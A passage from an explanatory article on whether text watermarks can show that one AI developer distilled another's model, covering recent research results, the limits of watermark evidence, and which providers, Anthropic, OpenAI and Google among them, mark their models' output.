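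*The Shape of Ownership* (2026) watermarks the semantic structure of a model's answers to one kind of question. The researchers trained students on 1,000 of the marked model's answers, a mix of grade-school mathematics and general instructions. When only 50 of the answers were about mathematics, the student gave a marked response to 57 of 100 mathematics questions, above the 22 needed to identify the teacher. With 200 mathematics answers, the number rose to 82. A student trained on no mathematics answers gave no marked responses, and neither did any student when asked general questions.

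This mark needs far less of the training data than WM-Basin does, though the two experiments are too different for a direct comparison. It also has to be in a subject the follower asks about.

This problem is worse for older fingerprints. The owner trains a model to give a strange answer to a secret question, then asks a suspect model the same question. *FPEdit* (2025) explains that the fingerprint survives distillation only if the distillation data includes the secret question and its answer. A follower that doesn't know the question is very unlikely to ask it, so these fingerprints are better for identifying copied weights than for identifying distillation.

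A text watermark also can't help when the student doesn't learn from the teacher's text. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and a model trained on grades may never see anything Claude wrote. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts a watermark in the scores instead. Students trained only on those scores showed detectable patterns in both the form of their answers and the way they solved problems. The watermark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more.

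### Watermarks compared with similarity

Two models can write alike because they learned from the same web pages, or because both are good at the same tasks. Neither cause would make a model favour a pattern that depends on Anthropic's secret key. A positive watermark test therefore identifies the source of the text much more precisely than a similar style does. It also shows who copied whom, because Anthropic's key marks only Claude's text. The probability that a flagged model was distilled still depends on how likely distillation was before the test, but a positive result is much stronger evidence when the false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

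Like similarity, watermarks don't show how the text reached the follower. The mark stays in Claude's answers when people publish them, so a developer's model could acquire it from the web, or from another company's distilled model, without the developer querying Claude. The 43 unmarked models in *Watermark Basins* had never seen watermarked text, so the false-positive rate measured on them doesn't cover such cases.

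WM-Basin performs poorly when only a little of the training text is watermarked, which offers some protection against false accusations. If Claude's answers make up 1 per cent of the web text a developer collects, WM-Basin would probably find nothing. But nobody has measured how often frontier models test positive after training on ordinary web data, and an accusation of distillation through an API would depend on that figure.

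The watermark can't identify the customer either. Anthropic says it contains no information about users, organisations or conversations. A provider could learn more by using a separate key for accounts it suspects, since very little text on the web would carry that key. If all accounts share one key, the watermark can show that Claude's text reached the follower's model, but the provider needs account records to show how.

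Like the other statistical tests, a watermark doesn't measure how much the student gained. In *Watermark Basins*, students that were fine-tuned further kept most of their mathematical ability, but their answers no longer carried the watermark.

### Which providers watermark their text

Before the summer of 2026, followers could collect most frontier models' answers through an API without any publicly known watermark. OpenAI had developed a watermark but not released it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that it had been ready for about a year, as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. Google, the exception among the leading developers, described using SynthID-Text in its Gemini chatbots in October 2024, according to *Watermarking text in LLM outputs*, but that statement did not cover its API. Google has also released SynthID-Text as open-source software.

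Article 50 of the EU's AI Act then changed providers' incentives by requiring them to make generated text identifiable by machine. Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* reports that existing providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The requirement is meant to tell people when they are reading AI-generated text, so any use against distillation is a by-product.

Anthropic has gone furthest. It announced on 14 August 2026 that future Claude models would watermark their text. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with watermarks, including older ones such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The watermarks apply worldwide, through Anthropic's API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Six of the older models may not carry them reliably under some settings.

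OpenAI took a narrower approach. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 5 October that the company would extend its marking of images and audio to text in the EU. The watermark, textGrain, is on by default only for ChatGPT and the coding product Codex in the EU. API customers anywhere must opt in, and can do so only for some models, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI To Add Invisible Watermarks To Text Generated By ChatGPT And Codex* (2026). A follower that wanted to distil would have no reason to opt in.

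Claude's is therefore the only major text API publicly known to watermark its output by default. Anthropic says that code, a main target of the distillation campaigns it has described, generally carries less of the watermark than other text because so many of the tokens have to be exact. OpenAI's detector has a similar limitation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is adding invisible watermarks to ChatGPT and Codex* reports that the detector found the watermark in about 95 per cent of 400-token passages on psychology, but ETV Bharat says it did much worse on mathematics.

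Outsiders can do little to check a provider's claims. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organisations such as regulators, journalists and independent researchers, and OpenAI restricts its own to approved researchers and expert groups. Both detectors look for a watermark in a piece of text, but WM-Basin also needs new answers from the teacher under the real key and hundreds of decoy keys, which only the provider can generate or authorise. A result from an independent auditor with that access could be much more credible than a provider's own announcement.

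No published accusation of distillation appears to use a watermark as evidence. The campaigns in Anthropic's September report took place in July 2026 or earlier, before the company had announced any watermark, and OpenAI's letter about DeepSeek dates from February. Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on 16 July, so a watermark can't show whether it learned from Claude. A watermark test could work on models that Chinese developers have trained since the autumn, if enough of their training data came from watermarked versions of Claude.
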